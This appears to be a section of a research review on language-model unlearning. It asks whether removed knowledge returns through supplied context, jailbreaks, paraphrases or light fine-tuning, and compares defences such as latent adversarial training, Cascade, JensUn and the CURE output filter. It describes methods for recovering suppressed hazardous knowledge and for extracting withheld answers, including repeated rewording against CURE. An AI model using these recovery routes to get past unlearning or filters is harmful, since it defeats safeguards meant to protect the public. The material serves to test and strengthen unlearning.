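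The paired questions also show how context can defeat a method that leaves the stored knowledge intact. ECO trains a classifier to recognise questions about the forget set, and corrupts the prompt when it finds one. The classifier judges the prompt as a whole, so a second question can change the result. In one example, adding a question about a retained author led the classifier to let the prompt through, and the model named both authors correctly. More often, ECO made the opposite mistake and blocked the retained question as well.

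Researchers could locate the damage by swapping activations between models. They would run the original model on the passage about Oyelaran, copy its activations there into the unlearned model, and have the unlearned model answer the question. If the answer is then "a lighthouse keeper", the fault was in how the unlearned model processed the passage, as the RMU mechanism predicts. If the answer is still "a schoolteacher", the penalty must act later, on the question or the answer. The original model's activations might carry its own memory of Oyelaran, so a passage that gives her father a made-up job would be safer.

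## If context brings nothing back, is the knowledge gone?

Knowledge that context fails to bring back is not necessarily gone, because fine-tuning can still restore it. A prompt can fail because unlearning has damaged the model too badly for it to use any prompt. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) put five examples from the forget set in front of an unlearned model's test inputs, and its accuracy rose from 0.00 to 0.01 per cent. Fine-tuning the same model raised its accuracy to 78.21 per cent, close to the original model's 78.90 per cent.

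Fine-tuning can uncover facts that a model still holds after unlearning, but it can also teach the model those facts again. The most convincing experiments therefore train the model on some of the unlearned facts and test it on others.

### Where prompts failed and training worked

Xu and colleagues used Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a forget set of research abstracts and computer code. They carried out 100 removal requests one after another, each with gradient ascent, then tried five ways of getting the forgotten material back.

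| Recovery attempt | Accuracy on the forget set, per cent | Distance from the original model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 31.66 |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 0.00 | 32.21 |
| Five forget-set examples in the prompt | 0.01 | 30.83 |
| Paraphrased inputs | 0.03 | 29.14 |
| Jailbreak prompt | 0.03 | 30.04 |
| Fine-tuning | 78.21 | 1.04 |

The last column measures how far the model's average activations are from the original model's, along the two directions in which the activations vary most. The prompts barely changed this distance, while fine-tuning reduced it almost to zero.

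But this model was badly broken. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same procedure cut accuracy on the retain set from 65.5 to 6.2 per cent. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 39.6 per cent to zero, and it did no better than guessing on a five-option test of common sense. A model in that state can't learn much from five examples on any subject. The result is good evidence that a failed prompt doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, but it is weak evidence about what prompts can do with an unlearned model that still works. Five biology examples did bring one NPO model almost back to its original score.

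The fine-tuning figure should also be interpreted cautiously, because the standard training data in these experiments was the forget set itself. Some fine-tuned models scored higher than the original, with one reaching 83.8 per cent. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning and then relearning a text strengthens useful features, but training a model on the test material again would also raise its score.

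They repeated the fine-tuning with other data, in amounts from 10 to 100 per cent of the forget set's size. The table gives accuracy on the forget set.

| Training data | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 67.28 | 75.77 | 77.13 | 79.20 |
| Retain set | 0.05 | 11.24 | 45.24 | 75.86 |
| Unrelated text | 0.02 | 6.48 | 38.83 | 65.66 |

Unrelated text can't have supplied the forgotten abstracts, so something in the weights must account for the rise to 65.66. But fine-tuning may mostly have repaired the model's general command of language rather than restored its memory of those abstracts. If accuracy here means the share of tokens predicted correctly, any competent model would do fairly well on English prose and code it had never seen. Running the same test on a model never trained on the forget set would show how much of the score depends on having seen it.

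### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by what fine-tuning can undo. Let E(w, S) be the accuracy of a model with weights w on a set of data S. The original weights are w₀, the weights after unlearning are w_u, and the weights after brief fine-tuning are w_r. Then

drop after unlearning = E(w₀, S) − E(w_u, S)

drop after fine-tuning = E(w₀, S) − E(w_r, S)

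Forgetting is reversible if the drop in performance on the forget set is close to zero after fine-tuning, and irreversible if the drop stays large. It is catastrophic if unlearning causes a large drop on both the retain set and the forget set. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

Gradient ascent can cause a drop in accuracy that fine-tuning mostly reverses, or one that it barely changes. With 100 unlearning requests and a learning rate of 0.000005, accuracy on the forget set fell to 9.1 per cent, and fine-tuning returned it to 80.0 per cent. With a learning rate six times higher, accuracy fell to zero and recovered only to 2.1 per cent after fine-tuning.

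That second model couldn't learn the answers even when trained on the forget set, which contained them. Its accuracy on the retain set stayed at 1.8 per cent. "Irreversible" is a fair description, but the model is ruined, so its failure to relearn doesn't show whether unlearning found and removed particular facts. A fine-tuning test should therefore check that the unlearned model can still learn something new.

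A single removal request usually did much less damage, and fine-tuning usually undid it. Xu and colleagues came closest to the ideal with a method that combines gradient ascent, a retain term and updates to only selected weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 37.8 per cent and rose to only 46.9 after fine-tuning on retain-set data, while retain-set accuracy fell by about 10 points and recovered slightly. They call this "seemingly" irreversible, which seems right, because they restricted the training data for this test, and in their main experiments a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance.

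### Training on some facts and testing others

Hu and colleagues set an early standard by keeping the answers out of the training text. They used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten TOFU authors, then fine-tuned it on question-and-answer pairs that left out one chosen book by each author. When asked to complete a list of one author's books, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning on pairs about a different book, it gave the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan". Fine-tuning produced the omitted titles more than 70 per cent of the time after light unlearning, less often after longer unlearning, and never with the never-trained control.

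Loosely related text also restored unlearned knowledge. Hu and colleagues took models that had unlearned dangerous biology and fine-tuned them on general public information about the subject, such as articles on influenza. In one example, GPT-4 scored the model's answer 8 before unlearning, 1 after it, and 8 again after the fine-tuning.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this idea into a general test. They collected facts where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, such as the years of unconnected events, and divided them at random into five parts. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five parts, then trained it on four of them (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth (157 questions).

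Suppose the facts are the birth years of invented people. Learning that one was born in 1961 doesn't reveal when another was born, so training on some of the birth years supplies none of the tested answers. It can only undo whatever stops the model from giving them. Deeb and Roger checked this by training a model that had never seen the invented birthdays. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2 per cent, against 25 for guessing, and some of the difference probably came from picking the best of many training runs.

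They measured success with a ratio:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after training) / (original model's accuracy after the same training)

For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent after gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, as long as general performance stayed within 5 per cent of the original. The rate slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scores 68 per cent, a rate of 88 per cent means a score of about 60 per cent, which is still 81 per cent of the original's advantage over guessing.

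Results differed for the invented birthdays, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning. Recovery was high after RMU but below 35 per cent after the other two methods. In a related experiment, a model trained on the birthdays scored 98 per cent. The never-trained model scored 31.2 per cent, which would be 32 per cent of that score. The other two methods may therefore have removed most of what fine-tuning had added. TOFU and MUSE also add knowledge by fine-tuning, so success on them may not carry over to knowledge from a model's original training.

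A failed recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some would leave the rest hidden. They tried to create a hard case by training a model to hide certain birthdays while still giving others from the same list. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 per cent, but their test quickly brought it back to 83 per cent.

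### The same test in a prompt

The prompt version would leave the weights unchanged. A researcher would put some of the forgotten facts in the prompt and ask about others that can't be worked out from them. For example, the prompt might give the occupations of several forgotten authors' fathers and then ask what Marit Oyelaran's father did. A model never trained on these facts would again serve as the control.

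Several few-shot experiments are already close to this. Sondej and colleagues, Pan and Wang, and Xu and colleagues all gave unlearned models a few items from the forgotten subject and tested the models on others. These experiments lack a set of facts chosen to be independent and a never-trained model for comparison. WMDP questions aren't always independent, and Deeb and Roger had to filter out those that relied on the same information. Hu and colleagues thought their fine-tuning attack might also work through in-context learning, but didn't test it. Peleg and colleagues put three questions about the subject in each test prompt, but these covered facts the model was meant to keep.

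Experiments should vary the form of the facts separately from their subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama-2 model forget ten TOFU authors, then tested whether fine-tuning would bring back their full names. One training set contained other questions about the same authors. The other contained questions about the full names of authors the model was meant to keep, written in the same sentence pattern as the test. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the set about the forgotten authors restored no names, while the set with the matching pattern restored names after a few updates.

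This result is striking because the questions about the forgotten authors contained their names. One even gave an author's name and birthplace together, which is nearly the tested fact in reverse. The names came back only with training text that didn't mention them, so they must have come from the weights.

A good prompt experiment would therefore need four conditions, combining either forgotten or retained authors in the prompt with either the same question pattern as the test or a different one. In one of Pan and Wang's Zephyr models, the form of the prompt also mattered more than its subject. Prompt length is a practical difficulty, because the 628 questions Deeb and Roger used for training might fill 50,000 tokens, and models use such long prompts less reliably. A first attempt should probably use a few dozen facts.

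### Resistance to fine-tuning in 2026

Standard methods still do badly on the split test, but the best new ones do much better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran it on Llama-3.1-8B with 80 per cent of the facts for training and 20 per cent for testing. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the MMLU score in the last column (the original model scored 65.1). The combined method adds their technique to two earlier ones.

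| Forget set and method | Original model | After unlearning | After training on other facts | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| WMDP cybersecurity, combined | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |
| WMDP biology, RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| WMDP biology, combined | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |
| Years of events, RMU | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
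| Years of events, combined | 68.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 | 63.8 |

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by where unlearning changes the model's activations. Most methods push them along a few directions in which activations vary a great deal, and which many different texts share. Training on almost any similar text pushes them back. The researchers derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that fine-tuning reverses along a given direction:

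share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of training steps, and c is a constant. If c·σ²·T is 3, training reverses 95 per cent of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same training reverses only 3 per cent.

Their technique removes the high-variance directions from the unlearning loss, so the changes build up elsewhere. It helped little when they added it to RMU alone, and cybersecurity accuracy still returned to 53.9 per cent. Most of the gain came only when they also used an earlier technique, which removes similar directions from each weight update. They tested only recovery by training and leave recovery through prompts to later work, so a model that resists retraining could still reveal the knowledge in response to an unusual question.

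Other results from 2026 are mixed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, favours combining NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains the model so that small changes to its weights don't undo the forgetting. Xiao and colleagues found that this technique helped inconsistently. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its own method and PDU both did worse after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set. Any model would learn something from such training, so comparison with a retrained model is more useful. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned with the paper's method relearned more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but didn't match the retrained one. Filtering the original training data also made the *Deep Ignorance* models strongly resistant to fine-tuning.

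### What should count as removed?

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, counts knowledge as erased if nothing recovers it while the weights stay fixed, whether a prompt, a password or a trigger phrase. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning may bring some of it back. Deeb and Roger ask for much more. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should be no different, apart from the randomness of training, from what they would have been had the other year been true. In symbols,

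I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, which is zero when one quantity reveals nothing about the other. Their split test is a practical approximation. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) takes a similar line, warning that a low score just after unlearning can reflect suppression and not durable removal.

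Dingeto's criterion makes sense for a model that users can reach only through prompts. If no prompt gets the answer out, it makes no practical difference to them that the weights still contain it. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may require only that information be hard enough to reach. But nobody can try every prompt. Peleg and colleagues asked an RMU model about 25 facts from the Challenger disaster, each in many wordings. Questions that named the disaster drew out only one fact, which on its own would have suggested that the knowledge was erased. Adding questions that only alluded to the disaster, for example as the disaster of January 1986, raised the total to 20, compared with 23 for the original model.

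Dingeto tests for knowledge using the model's activations instead of its replies. The method reads the activations at the end of each option in a multiple-choice question and picks the option whose activations most resemble those for correct answers to questions the model is known to get right. On Gemma-2-9B, it picked the correct answer 85 per cent of the time before unlearning and 39 per cent after RMU, close to the 35 per cent for questions the model never knew. On a circuit-broken model, it still picked the correct answer 90 per cent of the time. Dingeto takes the drop after RMU as evidence of erasure. But RMU scrambles activations, so a method that reads them could fail even if the facts remained in the weights. Deeb and Roger make the same point about simpler probes, which fail on RMU models even though jailbreaks can still get those models to answer.

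The stricter criterion is the right one when users can download the weights, since anyone who can run a model of this size can often fine-tune it too. The training data needn't be dangerous or even relevant. The cyber defence survey describes an experiment in which ten unrelated examples restored most of an RMU model's hazardous abilities. "Light training" needs a limit, because with enough training a model could learn the removed knowledge from scratch. A sensible rule is that fine-tuning should restore no more than it would teach a model never trained on that knowledge, given the same data and number of steps.

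Keeping a model's weights private doesn't always limit users to prompting. Hu and colleagues note that some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, which is all their attack requires. The split test is worth running even where a company doesn't offer fine-tuning, because if a little training on other facts brings the unlearned ones back, a prompt that nobody has tried yet may do so too.

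## Can removal be made to hold when relevant text is supplied, and at what cost?

Several recent methods make it harder to recover removed knowledge from an unlearned model through prompting, and usually lower its scores on general tests by a few points. But their main experiments supplied very little text. One put a summary of the removed subject in the prompt, two added questions and answers about facts the model should keep, and two mostly reworded the question. None tested whether the model could still answer from a passage that states the removed fact, so we don't know how much less useful these methods would make it to someone who has such a document.

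### Training against the strongest cue

Latent adversarial training makes the model practise forgetting under pressure. At each step, a search procedure called the adversary looks for a small change to the model's activations that best helps it produce the forgotten text. The developer then trains the model to fail even with that change in place. With h for the activations and δ for the change, the two sides of the basic version are

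adversary: choose δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, to minimise −log p(forgotten text | h + δ)

developer: choose w to minimise −log(1 − p(forgotten text | h + δ)) + R(w)

Here w stands for the weights, R(w) is the usual retain loss, and ε limits how hard the adversary can push.

This should help against hints. Text placed before a question changes the activations the model computes for the question, so the later layers receive a hint as just another change to their input. A model that withstands the change of a given size that most helps it recover the forgotten text should also withstand weaker ones. But a passage that states the answer also makes the forgotten text more likely, and the objective makes no exception for it.

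*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* tests the technique on the Who's Harry Potter method. The researchers first built a contrastive version of the method, which trains the model towards generic rewritten text and away from the original books, and then added the adversary. The last two columns give Familiarity scores when the prompt includes a three-paragraph summary or the first ten lines of the first book.

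| Model | MMLU | Summary | Opening lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2 | 0.467 | 0.575 | 0.705 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.463 | 0.071 | 0.037 |
| Contrastive version | 0.456 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| Contrastive version with adversary | 0.439 | 0.039 | 0.028 |

With the summary in the prompt, the adversary cut the contrastive version's score by two-thirds. That would mean about 23 fewer continuations with an unmistakable Harry Potter name per 300 prompts. Part of this reduction only undid harm from the contrastive training, which had made the model leak more after a summary than the plain method did. Compared with the plain method, the adversary lowered the score by slightly less than half and MMLU by 2.4 points. The opening lines brought back so little from any of the unlearned models that we can't conclude much from them.

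The benefit of adversarial training also depended on the set-up. In a second experiment, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights and scaled the adversary's perturbations to the directions in which activations naturally vary. The summary then raised the adversarially trained model's score from 0.050 to 0.119, only slightly below the contrastive version's 0.130.

A low score after a summary could mean that the model has lost its knowledge of the books, or that it now makes little use of text about them. Asking it a few questions about the summary itself, such as which school it mentions, would distinguish the two. Results on dangerous biology and cybersecurity suggest that much knowledge survives this kind of training. Retraining on two examples, up to 20 times, closed 60 per cent of the gap to the original model on average, compared with 75 per cent after training without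 the adversary.

### Closing several routes at once

*Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) adds three penalties to the ordinary retain loss, each aimed at a different stage between the question and the answer.

The first acts on the parts of the model that respond most to the forgotten material. For each candidate part i, the method computes

sᵢ = (mean squared activation on the forget set) − (mean squared activation on the retain set)

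It picks the 20 parts with the highest scores and penalises the excess. The second penalty averages the activations of those parts over the answer's tokens, maps the average to a point z inside a ball, and penalises its hyperbolic distance from the centre:

r = 2 artanh(‖z‖)

This distance grows quickly near the edge. It is 1.1 halfway out and 5.3 at 99 per cent of the way out. Yu and colleagues treat points near the edge as detailed and easy to tell apart, so pulling forgotten facts inwards should make them harder to distinguish. The third penalty raises the prediction error on the forgotten answers, much as gradient ascent does, and pushes harder until that error exceeds the error on retained answers by a set margin.

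The recovery test on TOFU used five kinds of prompt, including "clue" prompts, which supply no outside text despite their name. Two of the three clue templates blank out the last quarter of the question, giving the model less information than the original question, and the third repeats the question in full. Averaged over all five kinds of prompt, the original model reproduced 0.445 of the reference wording, NPO 0.268, RMU 0.288 and Cascade 0.043.

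A model never trained on the authors scored 0.304, and Cascade scored far below that because it tends to refuse. When asked what a forgotten author's father did, it replied that it wasn't sure it could help. Refusing may suit a developer who wants the model not to answer, but it makes the overlap score a poor measure of how much the model has forgotten.

Extraction strength, another of their measures, is closer to a test with supplied text. The model receives the question and the start of the correct answer, and the score depends on how early it can complete the rest word for word. If it needs the first k tokens of an n-token answer, the score is 1 − k/n. A score of 0.74 means the model needs about the first quarter of the answer, on average. The table shows results for TOFU's largest forget set.

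| Model | Wording reproduced: never trained | Cascade | Extraction strength: original | Never trained | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.43 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.74 |

After unlearning with Cascade, Gemma revealed almost nothing when asked directly but could finish most of an answer once someone had started it. Yu and colleagues criticise the same pattern in a Llama model that they had trained only to refuse. It scored 0.03 on wording overlap and 0.71 on extraction strength, and they argue that low overlap isn't enough when the answer remains easy to extract. By the same reasoning, Cascade mostly hid Gemma's knowledge rather than removing it.

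Cascade did much better on the two Llama models, where the internal penalties seem to have helped. With the third penalty alone, the extraction strength of Llama-3.2-3B was 0.64, compared with 0.18 for the full method. That model's usefulness score on TOFU fell moderately, from 0.67 to 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the never-trained model. In a separate test, Cascade lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 40.4 to 23.6 per cent without lowering MMLU, but that test, as reported, did not include supplied text.

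### Teaching the model to refuse

A developer can also train the model to give a set refusal. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, call their version JensUn. It trains the model to answer forgotten questions with "No idea" and to match the original model's predictions on everything in the retain set. Both terms use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

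JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The choice matters most at the start of training, when the model gives the refusal almost no probability. If q is the probability of the next refusal token, the sizes of the two possible gradients are

KL divergence: 2(1 − q)

Jensen–Shannon divergence: q(1 − q) ln((1 + q)/q)

When q is one in a thousand, the first is about 2.0 and the second about 0.007. At the start of training, the retain term has no gradient because the model still matches the original. KL training therefore begins with large changes that the retain term does not counteract, and Singh and colleagues found that the model's general quality never recovered. JensUn begins with small changes, and the two terms stay roughly in balance.

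The team tested it on 100 questions about five lesser-known historical subjects, such as the Cod Wars. They asked each question in 15 wordings, both alone and after three answered questions from the retain set, and counted a fact as forgotten only if every attempt failed. The answered questions can get the model to answer again, but they don't contain the removed facts.

| Method | Forgotten facts still known, per cent | Retained questions correct, per cent | Win rate against the original |
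|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.2-3B | 76.0 | 60.1 | 0.50 |
| NPO | 6.0 | 44.8 | 0.27 |
| RMU | 12.0 | 59.1 | 0.37 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 56.0 | 0.48 |

The win rate comes from a judge model that compares general replies, and 0.50 means that it rates them equally good. No prompt of any kind, including those with added examples, recovered a fact from JensUn. Removal was less complete for the famous people in RWKU, where 6 to 16 per cent of the facts survived, depending on the question format. Singh and colleagues tested only single questions and leave conversations that build up context over several turns to later work.

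Peleg and colleagues found that models trained with JensUn often start to refuse and then ramble. Their successor method, JensUn++, includes training that bears directly on supplied text. They put the first few words of the forgotten answer into the model's reply and teach it to break off and refuse from there. If the answer is that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, the model is trained to refuse after "73" as well as at the beginning. This targets the weakness that extraction strength measures.

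They made models forget four subjects one after another and again put three answered questions before each test question. This time the three questions were on the same subject as the test question, such as other facts about the shuttle, so they count as mild related context. The share of facts Llama knew fell from 95 per cent to 3 per cent with JensUn++, 14 per cent with JensUn and 29 per cent with NPO. With JensUn++, none of the replies to questions about forgotten subjects were gibberish, compared with 77 per cent with JensUn. Prompts in French and Spanish, role-play and other jailbreaks recovered no further facts from Llama after JensUn++.

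Removal lowered accuracy most on the facts closest to the removed ones. Accuracy on all retained questions fell from 53.2 to 51.6 per cent, but on questions about the same person or object as a removed fact it fell from 44.0 to 38.7 per cent. On a Ministral model, accuracy on these closely related questions fell from 38.7 to 29.3 per cent.

Those questions came without documents. If a pupil pasted in an encyclopedia article about the Challenger disaster and asked about it, the model would have to repeat facts it was trained to refuse to give, even after starting to answer. It was not trained to treat facts from a supplied article differently. I expect it to refuse, though it might still answer from the article if the refusal depends on the question appearing alone.

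### Checking the answer on its way out

A developer can also leave the model alone and inspect its replies. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, do this with a system called CURE:

1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. A keyword search compares the question and the draft with a list of facts to withhold, and returns the closest matches.
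3. A corrector, which is a small add-on to the same model, reads the question, the draft and the matches, and scores the draft as a leak or not.
4. If the draft leaks, the corrector rewrites it. Otherwise the user gets the draft unchanged.

With z₁ for the "leak" score and z₀ for the "no leak" score, the corrector rewrites the draft when

1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₀))) > τ

where the developer sets the threshold τ. The corrector first learns to spot leaks and imitate safe rewrites, most of the work of which GPT-4o supplies, and then learns to prefer the rewrite to the leaking draft. After that, a new removal request only needs a new entry on the list.

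Checking the answer catches leaks that a filter on the prompt misses. Kim and colleagues asked what career the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books" pursues. The question doesn't name the author, and the prompt filter ECO let it through. The model correctly answered that he is a civil engineer. On such indirect questions in TOFU, ECO cut leaks by 11 per cent relative to the original model and RMU cut them by 7 per cent. CURE, which checks the answer, cut them by 69 per cent, leaving almost a third.

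A simpler filter instructs the model to avoid the subject. On Zephyr, this lowered accuracy on WMDP biology from 62.5 to 52.6 per cent and on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, by about as much, from 54.6 to 44.3. CURE left MMLU at 54.5 but made answering TOFU questions take 1.32 times as long.

CURE's biology score looks almost too good. It answered 0.08 per cent of the questions correctly, or about one in 1,273, while nearly always choosing one of the four options. A model that knew nothing would get about 318 right by guessing. CURE does so badly because the corrector can see which answer to avoid, and that gives information away. One reply rules out one option. If a user could reword the question and the corrector chose evenly among the three wrong options each time, the chance of seeing all three after n replies would be

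1 − 3(2/3)ⁿ + 3(1/3)ⁿ

After ten replies, this is about 95 per cent, and the option that never appeared is the answer. A real corrector would probably vary its choices less, but declining to choose would be safer.

The list is also a problem when someone asks a company to delete their data, because CURE leaves the facts in the weights and puts a second, readable copy in the list. Keyword search may miss a draft in another language or in code, since it shares few words with the entries. Like any filter outside the model, CURE protects only a service that the developer runs, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the corrector out.

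Both kinds of filter have trouble with supplied documents. A prompt filter triggered by a person's name will react when that person pastes in their own record, and an answer filter will find that a correct summary of the record matches its list of facts. Kim and colleagues define a leak as information that can't be inferred from the question alone, which would allow the model to repeat what the user has supplied. But they label their training examples by whether the draft overlaps with the listed facts, so the corrector may not have learned this distinction, and their main experiments don't test whether it did.

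### Should the model read the passage?

Blocking answers taken from a supplied passage is most justified for hazardous subjects. Shumailov and colleagues want filters as well as unlearning, and O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models. On this view, a model that can't follow a virology paper is safer than one that can. Chen and colleagues apply similar reasoning to agents that fetch documents themselves. They trained an NPO agent to avoid seeking or revealing forgotten facts, which lowered its RWKU score with tools from 68.6 to 47.5, close to its score without tools.

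Peng and colleagues take the opposite view on material that is protected but harmless. A refusal protects nobody when users paste in their own medical notes or a book they own, because they already have the text.

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) explain the misunderstanding between the two sides by distinguishing between removing information from a model's parameters and suppressing it in the model's outputs. After removal, a model may still produce similar material by other means, while suppression leaves the information in the parameters. They also distinguish a model's outputs from what people do with them. They conclude that unlearning is not a general-purpose way to control what a generative model does.

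The distinction between removal and suppression helps determine whether a correct answer drawn from a pasted document counts as a failure. If the law requires a company to remove a person's data from a model, a correct answer from that person's own file is not evidence of a breach. If the aim is to stop the model from helping with a weapon, it hardly matters whether the answer comes from the prompt or the weights, so the developer needs suppression even if the knowledge has been removed from the weights.

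Some cases remain difficult. A stalker might paste in scattered facts about a private person and ask the model to work out where she lives. The stalker already has each fact, but the conclusion is new and harmful. An author's own manuscript and a pirated copy also look identical in a prompt. Training sets one response for everyone who sends the same text, regardless of who owns the document. A filter or an access rule on a hosted service can at least distinguish between accounts, which is a good reason to use training for removal and handle permissions in the service around the model.

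### Resisting hints while reading passages

For privacy and copyright, the ideal model would gain no more from a hint than a model never trained on the removed data, and would read a supplied passage as well as that model does. The table shows how far the main experiments have tested each requirement.

| Method | Related text or examples in the prompt | Passage that states the answer |
|---|---|---|
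| Latent adversarial training | Summary recovered little in one set-up, more in another | Not tested |
| Cascade | Not tested, though the start of an answer helped on some models | Not tested |
| JensUn and JensUn++ | Three retained questions recovered very little on the historical subjects | Not tested |
| CURE | Not tested | Not tested |
| RMU with the context term | Not tested | 97 to 99 per cent correct on the training passages |
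| Filtered training data | Sixteen examples helped somewhat | Nearly as good as the unfiltered model |

Filtering the training data comes closest to removal that holds when relevant text is supplied. It leaves little in the weights for a hint to bring back, and it avoids later training that could damage the model's reading comprehension. But it only works for material the developer can identify before training, so it can't help someone who asks for deletion afterwards.

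Among methods that work on a finished model, RMU with the context term is the most promising candidate, but a test with hints might expose a weakness. Because the context term trains the model to match the original, the model could learn to stop suppressing removed knowledge whenever the prompt contains a passage about a forgotten author. A passage about Marit Oyelaran's home town and novels would then bring back her father's job, even though the passage never mentions him, and the context term would have made hints more effective.

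Researchers could check this by giving the repaired model passages with the tested fact left out. They could also train against it. For each forgotten fact, the training set would contain three prompts:

- the question alone, where the target is the reply of a model that doesn't know
- the question with a related passage that omits the answer, where the target is the same kind of reply
- the question with a passage that gives a made-up answer, where the target is the made-up answer

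The second prompt trains the model not to recall unlearned knowledge just because a passage on the subject is present. The model can succeed on the third only by reading the supplied text. None of the methods in the table trains on all three prompts.
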